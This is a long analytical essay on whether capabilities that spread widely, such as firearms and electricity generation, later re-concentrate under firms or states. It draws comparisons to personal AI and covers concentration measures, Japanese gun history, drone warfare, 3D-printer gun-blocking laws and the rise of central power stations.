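# Whether powerful technologies stayed in many hands: six historical cases and personal AI

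## What it means for a capability to spread and to re-concentrate

A technology that reaches millions of people may stay widespread, or a few companies or the state may end up controlling it. A capability is something a person or group can do with a technology, such as sending a message that only the recipient can read. The historical question is whether people kept powerful capabilities after many had gained them.

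The question matters for personal AI (an AI system that works for one individual) because such systems are now reaching ordinary buyers. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026). Forecasts of who will control these systems conflict. Ahn expects much of AI to move onto people's own devices (*How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, 2026). The computer scientist Boaz Barak worries that the few parties able to afford the largest systems will capture their value (*All Watched Over*, Windows on Theory, 2026).

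Diffusion is the spread of a capability from a few holders to many. Re-concentration is the return of control over that capability to a few companies or to the state. Control includes setting the price and terms and deciding who gets cut off, so a capability can re-concentrate even while more people use it.

The frontier is the strongest form of a capability that anyone holds at a given time. The lag is the time from when the frontier reaches a level to when the wider public can hold that level. If a laboratory builds the first model of some strength in January and anyone can download an equally strong one in May, the lag at that level is four months.

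### Five layers

Arguments about whether a technology is "open" or "centralized" are often unresolved because a capability depends on several things, and different people may control each. Most of these things fall into five layers, all of which email has.

| Layer | What it covers | In email |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How the technology works and how to make it | Anyone can read the published standards |
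| Tool | The device or program that does the work | Anyone can download mail software, including the software for a server |
| Infrastructure | The shared systems a tool needs in order to work | A small number of large providers run the servers most people rely on |
| Distribution | The channels through which users get a tool or are reached by it | The large providers' filters decide which messages arrive in the inbox |
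| Permission | The legal or technical right to make, own, release or use the tool | Nobody needs a licence to run a mail server |

The internet engineer Mark Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, explains how email came to be split in this way. The standards define a role for servers that route messages and let anyone run one. But defences against spam have grown so complicated that running a server is now a chore, and most people hand the job to a specialist. Large specialists gain a further advantage because each provider sets its own rules about what counts as spam. If a very large provider rejects mail from a very small one, the small one loses most of its correspondents and has little recourse, while the large one would lose very little if the small one rejected its mail.

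Someone who calls email an open system and someone who says a few companies run it can both be right, because they are talking about different layers. Nottingham observes more generally that attempts to decentralize one part of a system often just shift centralization elsewhere, for instance into its governance or day-to-day operation.

The pattern is similar for open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models had only four substantive providers in 2025, while open models had far more. Yet adoption of the open models was "brutally concentrated" among a few providers.

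A chokepoint is a place through which most use of a capability must pass, so whoever controls it can refuse access or charge for it. Nottingham adds that the controller can usually monitor use as well as block it, and that a state with authority over the controller can use both powers. This is one way control by companies becomes control by governments.

A concentrated layer is a chokepoint only when it is hard to get around. A user who dislikes one large mail provider can move to another or use two at once, which weakens each provider's hold.

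### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few holders, often the top four. The other common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A market with a single firm scores 100 squared, or 10,000, while one with countless tiny firms scores close to zero.

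Suppose ten sellers each have 10 percent of a market. Each contributes 100 to the index, which totals 1,000. If one seller instead has 55 percent and the other nine have 5 percent each, the large seller contributes 3,025, the small ones contribute 25 each, and the index is 3,250. Both markets have ten sellers, so counting sellers would not show the difference. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about three for the second market.

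The top-four share would catch this change, since it rises from 40 to 70 percent, but it can miss others. If four firms have 17.5 percent each and six have 5 percent each, the top four again hold 70 percent, but the index is only 1,375 because no single firm dominates. Older US merger guidelines, in the section *Concentration and Market Shares*, preferred the index because it reflects how the top four divide their share and what the rest of the market looks like, and because it weights large firms more heavily.

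US agencies treat a score between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is above the upper threshold, and a market of six equal firms scores 1,667, just below it. The department's *Guideline 1* also treats a merged firm's share above 30 percent as a warning sign. These thresholds are conventions for judging mergers, and the agencies raised the index thresholds in 2010 before later returning to the original ones.

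Deciding what to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion market, meaning all retail in the world. Amazon's share of online sales in the United States is many times larger. User numbers raise a related difficulty. OpenAI, in *The work now within reach*, reports more than one billion weekly users, which is strong evidence of diffusion but is not a market share, because the same person may use three providers in a week.

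The index does not measure re-concentration in the permission layer. If a state takes the power to decide who may own a tool, fifty manufacturers may go on selling it with the same market shares as before, so one has to read the rules to see who can refuse whom. Where good sales figures are missing, as is common in older cases, a count of significant competitors is a reasonable substitute, and the US agencies allow it for the same reason.

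### What draws a capability back together

Three causes come up again and again in explanations of re-concentration: network effects, economies of scale in infrastructure, and regulation.

A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone user gains directly when more people have telephones. A computer user gains indirectly when more people buy the same computer, because more firms then write software for it.

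A market can tip toward one service even when its rival is just as good. For example, two equally good messaging services might have 60 and 40 users, with no way to send messages between them. If each user values every person they can reach at 10 cents a month, the larger service is worth $6 a month to a newcomer and the smaller one $4. The newcomer will join the larger service unless the smaller one is more than $2 a month cheaper, and each person who joins the larger service widens the gap for the next. After 100 people have done so, the services have 160 and 40 users, and the smaller one would have to be more than $12 a month cheaper to attract anyone.

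The result depends on the assumption that the services do not connect. If messages could pass between them, every user could reach all the others from either service and the $12 gap would vanish. This is why large firms often prefer incompatibility, and why Klemperer recommends that policymakers lean cautiously towards compatibility. Incompatibility can still benefit some users, because firms may compete fiercely for the early adopters who will decide which firm wins, and pass some of the later profit to them as low prices. But *Coordination and Lock-In*, the longer survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), finds that incompatibility more often weakens competition, and that entry becomes hard once a market has tipped. Some economists doubt that network effects matter this much in general, which Klemperer calls probably a minority view.

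Switching costs are what a user loses by leaving one provider for another, such as the trouble of moving a bank account or the hours spent learning a program. If leaving costs a customer $60 in time and lost records, a customer who moves to a rival that is $3 a month cheaper needs 20 months to break even. Like network effects, switching costs discourage users from leaving, but they come from a user's own past choices rather than from other users.

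Switching costs alone do not make big firms bigger. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a firm that has many captive customers and must charge everyone the same price would rather raise that price than fight for new customers. This leaves room for a small entrant, and large shares then tend to shrink. Lock-in by itself is therefore weak evidence of re-concentration, and one has to check whether market shares moved.

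Economies of scale mean that cost per unit falls as a producer grows. Suppose a plant or data centre costs $1 million a year to keep running, plus $5 for each customer it serves. With 10,000 customers the cost is $105 each. With 100,000 it is $15, with a million it is $6, and with ten million it is $5.10. A small producer can't compete on price, but growing from one million customers to ten million saves only 90 cents per customer. Past a certain size, further growth saves so little that several big producers can survive side by side if total demand is large enough. Economies of scale therefore explain well why households and small firms stop making something for themselves, but are a weaker explanation for why only one company should be left.

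The savings can also benefit the public. Nottingham points out that scale may lower prices, improve quality, and make possible a service that no small operator could afford to run. Users who give up their own equipment for a cheaper shared service are often making a sensible choice individually, and the loss of control is a side effect of all those choices together.

Regulation acts mainly on the permission layer. A licence requirement or a ban gives the state a say over who may hold a tool. Regulation can also unintentionally favour a few companies when only large firms can afford to comply. Other rules can spread a capability by forcing rivals to connect or by breaking up a monopoly, so the fact that a technology was regulated does not show whether regulation spread or concentrated it.

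The causes are also hard to separate. A government can supervise ten companies much more easily than ten million households, so economic concentration often comes first and makes regulation practical. In other cases a rule comes first and creates the large firms. The order of events helps distinguish these cases, as does comparing countries that had the same technology under different rules.

### When the frontier moves instead

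A fourth possibility is that the public keeps the tool it has but no longer has access to the strongest form of the capability.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which steadily raise the performance that a given sum of money can buy when training AI models. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, including for the richest developers.

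An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose that every tenfold rise in spending or efficiency adds one point of performance, and that efficiency improves tenfold every two years. A small developer with $1 million starts at 1 point, and a large one with $100 million starts at 3. After four years the small developer has 3 points, as many as the large one started with, and the large one has 5. The capability has spread, but the gap is still 2 points. If the large developer also raises its budget tenfold during those four years, the gap grows to 3 points. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others.

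The large developer's advantage eventually disappears if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Suppose that no system can score above 4 points, or that nobody has any use for a higher score. The large developer then reaches 4 after two years, and the small one catches up four years later. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Whether further progress at the frontier matters to ordinary people therefore depends on the use. In trading or a lawsuit, where one side's system works against the other's, a small lead may decide the outcome, and last year's model may be of little help even if it is free. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may use its head start to build up network effects and economies of scale, and so keep its position after its lead in performance has disappeared.

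The lag between open and closed models is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the best closed models start improving faster, a constant four-month lag will become a larger gap in points. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Also, not every model that people can download will run on a home computer. For models that fit on consumer hardware, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was up to a year.

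### The cases

The evidence comes from six technologies that each put something powerful within reach of many people or small organisations: firearms, electricity generation, radio broadcasting, personal computers, the early web and encryption. The main reason for comparing them is that their outcomes differ. If all six had fallen to monopolies, comparing them would not reveal what protects a technology from monopoly.

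The six cases are a small, non-random sample. Four concern information and communication. Personal computers, the web and encryption also share many of the same companies and much of the same period, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would. The sample leaves out technologies that never spread and those, like the bicycle, that spread without much of a struggle over control. Six such cases cannot show how likely personal AI is to stay in many hands or re-concentrate, and they are weak support for any general law, including the recurring cycle from open to closed that the legal scholar Tim Wu has proposed for information industries. They are better suited to checking, layer by layer, whether a supposed cause was present before control narrowed and whether it could have narrowed control by itself.

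## Firearms

Firearms are the oldest of the six cases, and hundreds of millions of civilians own one. But states still have far stronger weapons than their citizens, and in most countries they also decide who may own a gun.

### Orwell's rule

In October 1945, two months after the atomic bombs fell on Japan, the English novelist George Orwell wrote a short essay, *You and the Atom Bomb*, for the magazine *Tribune*. He complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to manufacture. This mattered because he thought it generally true of history that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance." He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades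 as democratic ones.

He then traced the rule through two centuries. Almost any country could make the flintlock musket, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians and Moroccans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After the rifle, he argued, every military advance favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought there might be only two before long.

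The bomb looked likely to take this further, because only three or four countries had the industry to build it. Orwell expected its owners to tacitly agree not to use it on one another, leaving them free to threaten everybody else.

Orwell qualifies the rule in two ways. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and the trend might reverse if someone discovered a weapon, or a method of fighting, that did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant. He thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

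The argument covers two layers, the tool and the infrastructure that produces it, but leaves out permission. It therefore doesn't account for a government that lets people keep a simple weapon but controls when they may fire it, as Japan's did for more than two centuries.

### Japan kept its guns

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan fought its civil wars with firearms, then stopped using them for over 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. In the American gun debate, supporters of gun control cite the story as a successful precedent, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel argues that giving up guns took a totalitarian dictatorship on an isolated island.

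Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) explains why Japanese historians reject Perrin's claim that Japan gave up the gun. Popular accounts usually begin with the Sword Hunting Ordinance of 1588, in which the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to give up swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the ordinance's second article mentions only swords and short swords, and its main purpose was to stop villagers from carrying the weapons that marked a man as a warrior. Other orders from the period explicitly let villagers keep guns for hunting boar, deer and other pests.

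The lords who governed Japan's domains kept records of guns, and Enomoto collects several of the counts.

| Place | Year | Guns in villages | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain (major parts) | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Kumamoto domain (major parts) | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 | The domain's warriors had 200 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
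| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 | |

The Kumamoto figures are the strongest evidence against Perrin's claim, because the number of village guns there rose by a third during the years when Japan was supposedly abandoning them. The Shiiba villages had nearly one gun for every two households. These records are local, and Shiiba was hunting country, so they do not give a national total, but they are enough to show that Japan still had guns.

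The Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638 shows what villagers could do with guns. An estimated 14,000 of them rose against their lords, and a government force of about 120,000 with cannons struggled to defeat them. The lord of one of the domains then took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

### How the state took control of gun use

The rulers centralized the right to use force. Before Toyotomi unified Japan, villages had to defend themselves against bandits and aggressive neighbours. Toyotomi settled boundary disputes between domains, suppressed piracy and sent quarrels between villages to court. In 1610 the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1867, forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in fights over land or water, and threatened to kill everyone in any village that disobeyed. Enomoto describes villages that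 owned hundreds of weapons but avoided fighting each other because they feared the government's response. Villagers also had less need to go armed once the domains had taken over security.

The guns officially belonged to the domain, which kept detailed registers, but the villages decided who could be trusted with one. When one man asked to keep using his gun for another year, his village judged him selfish and gave it to someone else. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals, and the lords mostly refrained from shooting too. According to Enomoto, this was largely because the lords would have lost their legitimacy by shooting at villagers. The thousand guns in the villages may have made the lords more careful about their legitimacy, as Orwell might have argued, but the evidence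 does not separate concern for legitimacy from fear of the guns.

The arrangement weakened in the nineteenth century, as landless people and masterless warriors multiplied and rural people began to see guns more as weapons than as farm tools. The new Meiji government still did not try to disarm everyone. Its 1872 rules required a licence for military-style firearms but left hunting guns alone.

So the state again decided who could use guns, while the guns themselves stayed in the villages. It did this by offering security, registering the guns and savagely punishing private fighting. Network effects and economies of scale played no part. This counts against Orwell's rule, since a fairly cheap weapon was common in the countryside for two and a half centuries under an unelected government. But the government had the cannons, and Orwell did allow for exceptions.

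Japanese civilians lost the guns themselves only in 1945 and 1946, after Japan's defeat in the Second World War. The Allied occupation ordered the government to collect all arms from ordinary people, some of whom were former soldiers. The government objected that the police had already registered civilian firearms and had them under control, but the Allies refused to compromise. In November 1945 the Interior Ministry told the police to inspect every household. Rumours spread, some of them from the police, that the occupation troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone with a weapon. Frightened people handed in their arms or buried them.

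By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated about 815,000 firearms (395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting rifles, 22,994 machine guns and 11,916 handguns) and nearly 900,000 Japanese swords. The machine guns must have been military equipment, and many of the ordinary rifles probably were too, so the hunting rifles better indicate what civilians had owned before the war. An ordinance of June 1946 banned civilian possession in principle but allowed licences for hunting guns, and a law of 1958 kept the ban. Enomoto concludes that Japan's strict modern rules grew out of the disarming of a defeated enemy. Forced disarmament does not explain why the Japanese public has supported the rules since, and Enomoto leaves that question open.

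### A billion guns and the weapons that only states hold

Few countries have followed Japan. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that civilians held 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms in 2017, or 85 percent. Armed forces had 133 million and police forces 23 million. The civilian total had risen from 650 million in 2006, though better counting may account for some of the rise. All these figures are estimates because many countries have no complete register. Civilian guns are also unevenly spread, with close to half in the United States.

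By this count, states hold a minority of the world's firearms. But the count is a poor guide to power, because it treats a farmer's shotgun and a soldier's machine gun as equal and leaves out artillery, tanks, aircraft and missiles. The public still has rifles, but they are no longer the most powerful weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, more than Orwell expected, but no private group has any.

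Researchers have used data on past wars to test whether rifles still give the weak a chance against such armies. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) sorted 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 by how the two sides fought. They called a war irregular if lightly armed rebels avoided open battle with a stronger state army, and conventional if both sides had heavy weapons and held front lines. In the remaining wars, both sides were weak and lightly armed.

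About two thirds of the civil wars that began during the Cold War were irregular, compared with about a quarter of those that began afterwards. Cheap rifles did not become scarce in 1991, so their availability cannot explain the drop. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the higher Cold War share to the superpowers, which supplied rebels with money, arms and training, and to the revolutionary ideas and guerrilla doctrine that spread in the same period. This suggests that successful rebels needed more than cheap weapons, and often got the rest from another state.

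A longer series also counts against Orwell's view. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century, when Orwell thought the rifle helped the weak. They did so much less often in the twentieth, after armies had acquired the expensive machines he associated with tyranny. Lyall and Wilson argue that the machines were part of the reason, because soldiers who travel in vehicles and draw their supplies from distant bases have less contact with local people, and so find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else.

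The correlation has other possible explanations. Foreign support for the insurgents and the army's status as an occupier were also associated with the army's defeat, and many twentieth-century insurgents were fighting colonial powers that could withdraw. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the claim that every advance after the rifle favoured the state. Light weapons improved too. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle a few years after Orwell's essay, and guerrillas on several continents were soon using it.

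I would not use these studies to defend private gun ownership as a check on government. They concern organized rebels in wars, often with foreign help, and a state that fails to defeat an insurgency may be replaced by a worse state.

### Drones

The small drone is the closest thing yet to the exception Orwell allowed for. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera, costs a few hundred dollars and can disable a tank worth millions. Small workshops can assemble one from parts that hobbyists also buy. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment being damaged or destroyed in Ukraine.

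The same report estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. If a drone costs $500 and 70 percent fail, each one that reaches its target costs about $1,700, still far less than a tank. But jamming and other defences are the kind of "answer" to a weapon that Orwell had in mind, and an army has to keep replacing the drones it loses. Ukraine was using millions of them and had a government to pay for them. Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and many of the motors and batteries that other builders need, and Beijing has tightened its export controls on such parts since 2023. Drone assembly has therefore spread widely, but the infrastructure it depends on is concentrated in one country.

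Myanmar is a better test of what drones do for people fighting their own government. In an offensive that began in October 2023, rebel groups used modified commercial drones to help overrun army posts. These cheap drones gave them an advantage for a year or two, until the army acquired jammers and larger numbers of drones itself. By 2025 the army was retaking towns. One war is too little evidence for a general conclusion, and the rebels still hold a great deal of territory that they did not have before.

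### Regulating the machine that makes the gun

Governments have also begun to restrict what people are permitted to do with drones and 3D printers. New York's 2026 budget bill created new crimes of "unlawful use of a drone", according to the State Assembly's summary. The bill also created crimes of using 3D printers to make untraceable guns and set technical requirements for the printers. It became law on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026).

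A 3D printer builds objects in layers from a digital design, so it moves gun-making from the factory towards the home. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a price of a few hundred dollars for some printers now on sale and a trade association's estimate that the number worldwide rose from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. In 2017 police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns linked to crimes. In 2023 they sent nearly 27,500. The federal report behind those figures does not specify how many were 3D-printed, and police may also have become more diligent about submitting them.

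Earlier laws applied to the maker or the gun. Eleven US states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, and six more require serial numbers. New York's law instead applies to the equipment. The New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has hardware or software that checks each design and prevents the printing of guns and illegal gun parts. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* defines printers broadly enough to include machines that cut material away from a block.

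The requirement does not apply yet. A working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. If the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write rules until the group finds that it is. Lieb reports that the mandate would begin in 2029 at the earliest.

California's law, AB 2047, is weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 26, 2026, in a package of ten gun bills. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) describes the package as partly a response to "emerging threats". Earlier versions of AB 2047, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have banned the sale of printers without blockers from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable a blocker to make guns. Legislators dropped both provisions.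 The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the law depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards.

From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If the standard appeared just before July 2029, the ban could therefore start as late as 2032. If no standard exists by July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking.

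No such standard exists yet. In the trade-press article *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that there never will be one, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, and concludes that the law is "effectively neutered". A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb that the technique is mature and ready to use. Both sources have an interest in the answer. A filter could work well on known files but badly on new designs whose authors try to disguise them, which are certainly harder to recognize.

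Even a good filter would also block many harmless prints. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and a filter catches 95 percent of those while wrongly stopping 1 percent of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, or about 105 harmless ones for each gun part. These numbers are invented, but any filter whose false-alarm rate is much higher than the share of jobs that are gun parts has the same problem. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this worry with Lieb, and added that sending designs to an online service for checking would expose people's private work.

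If blocking did work, it would create a central point of control. New York may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer manufacturers and software vendors. Whoever maintained that library and the software that used it would influence what every new printer in the state could make. Manufacturers might well fit the same blocker to printers sold elsewhere, which would extend the rule to places that never adopted it.

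Printers already in people's homes are a large gap in both laws. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, notes that California exempts existing machines, and the New York section covers sale and delivery, not ownership. But California's ban would apply to anyone who sells a printer without a blocker, with no exception for second-hand ones, so an owner could keep an old printer, use it or give it away, but apparently not sell it. Limits on releasing AI models face a similar difficulty with copies that people have already downloaded. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told Lieb that "it's not going to work", since criminals will alter their designs or print somewhere else.

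## Electricity generation: from private plants to central stations

States regained control of firearms mainly through legal restrictions, whereas control of electricity generation narrowed mainly because of cost. In the 1890s, American factories and large hotels that wanted electric light commonly generated their own power on site. By the late 1920s, utilities supplied most of the electricity that drove factory motors, although factories could still legally generate their own.

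### Power in the basement

*Electric Light and Power* (Gould, 1946) dates the commercial industry to 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York. It was a central station, a power plant that sells electricity over wires to many customers, and it started with 59 customers. Edison also sold isolated plants, each with a steam engine and generator for a single building. These did better at first, and by 1886 Edison's company had installed 702 isolated plants and 58 central stations. The banker J. P. Morgan had an isolated plant behind his New York house, and its vibration annoyed the neighbours.

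Early central stations supplied low-voltage direct current, which could travel only a few blocks before losing too much power in the wires, so many buildings had no station within reach. A building that already burned coal for heat could generate its own electricity and warm its rooms with the engine's exhaust steam. Power from the network was also expensive and unreliable at the time, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

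Whether a private plant saved money depended on how much power its owner needed. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of factory electrification, describes an 1891 comparison in which the engineer Louis Bell found that buying electricity was usually cheaper for small users, because small steam engines wasted fuel. A large factory did better with its own engine. Power usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a factory's output, so a manager had little reason to scrap a working engine to save part of that expense. As late as 1907, a magazine article quoted in Giberson's *The central station and the isolated plant* called the choice "a most difficult problem" for many industrial managers.

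### Why a shared station needs less capacity

Suppose a workshop uses 100 kilowatts for ten hours during the day and 20 kilowatts the rest of the time. A hotel nearby uses 100 kilowatts for five hours in the evening and 20 kilowatts otherwise. With separate plants, each must install 100 kilowatts, or 200 in all. But because they never peak together, their combined demand never exceeds 120 kilowatts, and a shared station of that size can serve both.

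The shared station also uses its equipment more fully. Load factor is the average load over a period divided by the peak load. The workshop and hotel together use 2,160 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 90 kilowatts, so the shared station has a load factor of 90/120, or 75 percent. The two private plants produce the same average from 200 kilowatts of equipment, or 45 percent of their capacity.

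Load factor affects the price because an idle generator costs almost as much to own as a busy one. With 8,760 hours in a year, the cost of a kilowatt-hour is roughly:

yearly cost of a kilowatt of capacity ÷ (8,760 × load factor) + fuel cost per kilowatt-hour

If a kilowatt of capacity costs $50 a year and fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt-hour costs about 2.3 cents from the private plants and 1.8 cents from the shared station. At a load factor of 10 percent, it would cost 6.7 cents.

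The shared station saves $4,000 a year on capacity, but it also needs wires. If the wires cost more than that, the basement plants are cheaper. Sharing saves no capacity if the customers' demand peaks at the same time. Two theatres that each need 100 kilowatts at eight in the evening need 200 kilowatts whether or not they share a station. Sharing can also reduce the number of spare engines. Ten private plants need ten spares if each is to keep running through a breakdown, while a station serving the same ten customers might need only one or two.

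None of this requires a network effect. A hotel's lamps don't become more useful when a workshop buys from the same station, and the hotel gains only if the workshop's business lowers the price. The same arithmetic applies to other expensive equipment that sits idle for much of the day, including a home computer bought to run AI models that a shared server could run instead.

### Insull in Chicago

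Samuel Insull, an Englishman who had been Edison's secretary, moved to Chicago in 1892 to run the Chicago Edison Company. The power station he took over was one of about 20, according to PBS. The Encyclopedia of Chicago says that he gained a virtual monopoly of the city's central-station service within ten years by undercutting rivals and winning contracts to power the transit companies.

Insull explained the economics to engineering students in 1898, in a lecture published as *The Development Of The Central Station* in the Scientific American Supplement. He argued that interest on the investment was the largest part of the cost, so a company should look for customers with "a low maximum and long average use." He gave load factors of less than 4 percent for an office building, about 7 percent for a small fancy-goods store, 25 percent for a large dry-goods store, about 35 percent for users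 of motor power and 48 percent for an all-night restaurant. He calculated that, to break even on each, a company would have to charge the worst customer over four times as much per unit as the best.

The calculation assumes that every customer needs its own share of the station's capacity, which is too pessimistic. In the example above, the hotel's peak is 100 kilowatts, but the station needs only 20 kilowatts more capacity to serve it as well as the workshop. A customer with a poor load factor can therefore be cheap to serve if its peak comes when others are using little. Chicago Edison's own load factor was about 48 percent on a December day in 1897 and nearly 60 percent on a day the following May, higher than that of almost any customer type Insull listed. The comparison is rough because his customer figures appear to cover a whole year.

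Utilities across the country looked for daytime customers. According to Gould, lighting's share of central stations' revenue fell from 85 percent in 1902 to 61 percent in 1917, while the share from power for motors rose from 12 to 35 percent. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them free.

Two technical changes made large stations cheaper still. Alternating current, which utilities increasingly supplied after 1895, could travel long distances economically, so one station could reach many more customers. Steam turbines cost less per kilowatt than steam engines, and their cost fell faster with size. But a large turbine needed enough customers to keep it busy, which gave utilities a reason to buy their neighbours. In 1910 Insull extended the method to the countryside north of Chicago. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog,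 he wired 22 towns and 125 farms, bought ten isolated plants and scrapped nine of them. Most of the towns had previously had no electricity.

### How quickly the shares changed

The best long series covers factories. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the horsepower of factory motors run on purchased electricity and of those run on electricity the factory generated itself. The last column shows the shares calculated from these figures.

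| Year | Motors on the factory's own electricity (thousand horsepower) | Motors on purchased electricity (thousand horsepower) | Share on own electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 297 | 178 | 63% |
| 1904 | 1,089 | 428 | 72% |
| 1909 | 2,913 | 1,669 | 64% |
| 1914 | 4,684 | 3,707 | 56% |
| 1919 | 6,647 | 8,965 | 43% |
| 1929 | 12,050 | 21,794 | 36% |
| 1939 | 16,011 | 28,816 | 36% |
| 1954 | 19,168 | 72,337 | 21% |
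| 1962 | 21,054 | 105,728 | 17% |

Self-generation's share rose until at least 1904, more than twenty years after Pearl Street opened, then fell for most of the next six decades. The horsepower it drove never fell between the years shown. Utilities overtook private plants mainly by supplying new demand. Devine explains that they had more success with firms putting up new buildings than with firms that already owned generators. Some new customers were small manufacturers that had rented space in a large building and used power from a shaft turned by the landlord's engine. These manufacturers first got electricity by buying it from a utility.

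Central stations supplied about 42 percent of US electricity in 1902, 41 percent in 1907, 46 percent in 1912 and 58 percent in 1917. Most of the rest came from industrial plants and electric railways. These percentages are Gould's estimates of central-station output divided by the totals in the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. They are approximate because many early stations had no meters and guessed their output.

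The utilities' share reached 97 percent in 1979. In 2024 industrial plants generated 137 billion of the roughly 4,300 billion kilowatt-hours that the EIA recorded from utility-scale plants, or about 3 percent. Factories still generate their own power where they need a lot of steam and have waste to burn, as in paper and chemicals. BIC Magazine, a trade publication, reports that US manufacturers as a group generated 11 to 13 percent of the electricity they used between 2006 and 2016.

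### The monopoly Insull asked for

A company that wanted to run wires under or over city streets needed the city's permission, called a franchise. In Chicago this invited bribery. In 1897 a group of aldermen granted a 50-year franchise to their own company, Commonwealth Electric, apparently expecting Insull to pay heavily for it. But Insull had secured exclusive rights to buy the leading American manufacturers' equipment in the city, so the new company could not easily build a station. He bought the company cheaply and got its franchise too.

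Meanwhile, many cities were taking over private electric companies. Freeing Energy's *How Edison's protege made the power industry into a regulated monopoly* describes Insull's alternative: one private company serving each area under the supervision of a state commission. He argued that cities lacked the expertise to run a utility, and that competing companies would build duplicate lines and plants at customers' expense. He proposed state regulation to the industry's national association in 1898. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed.

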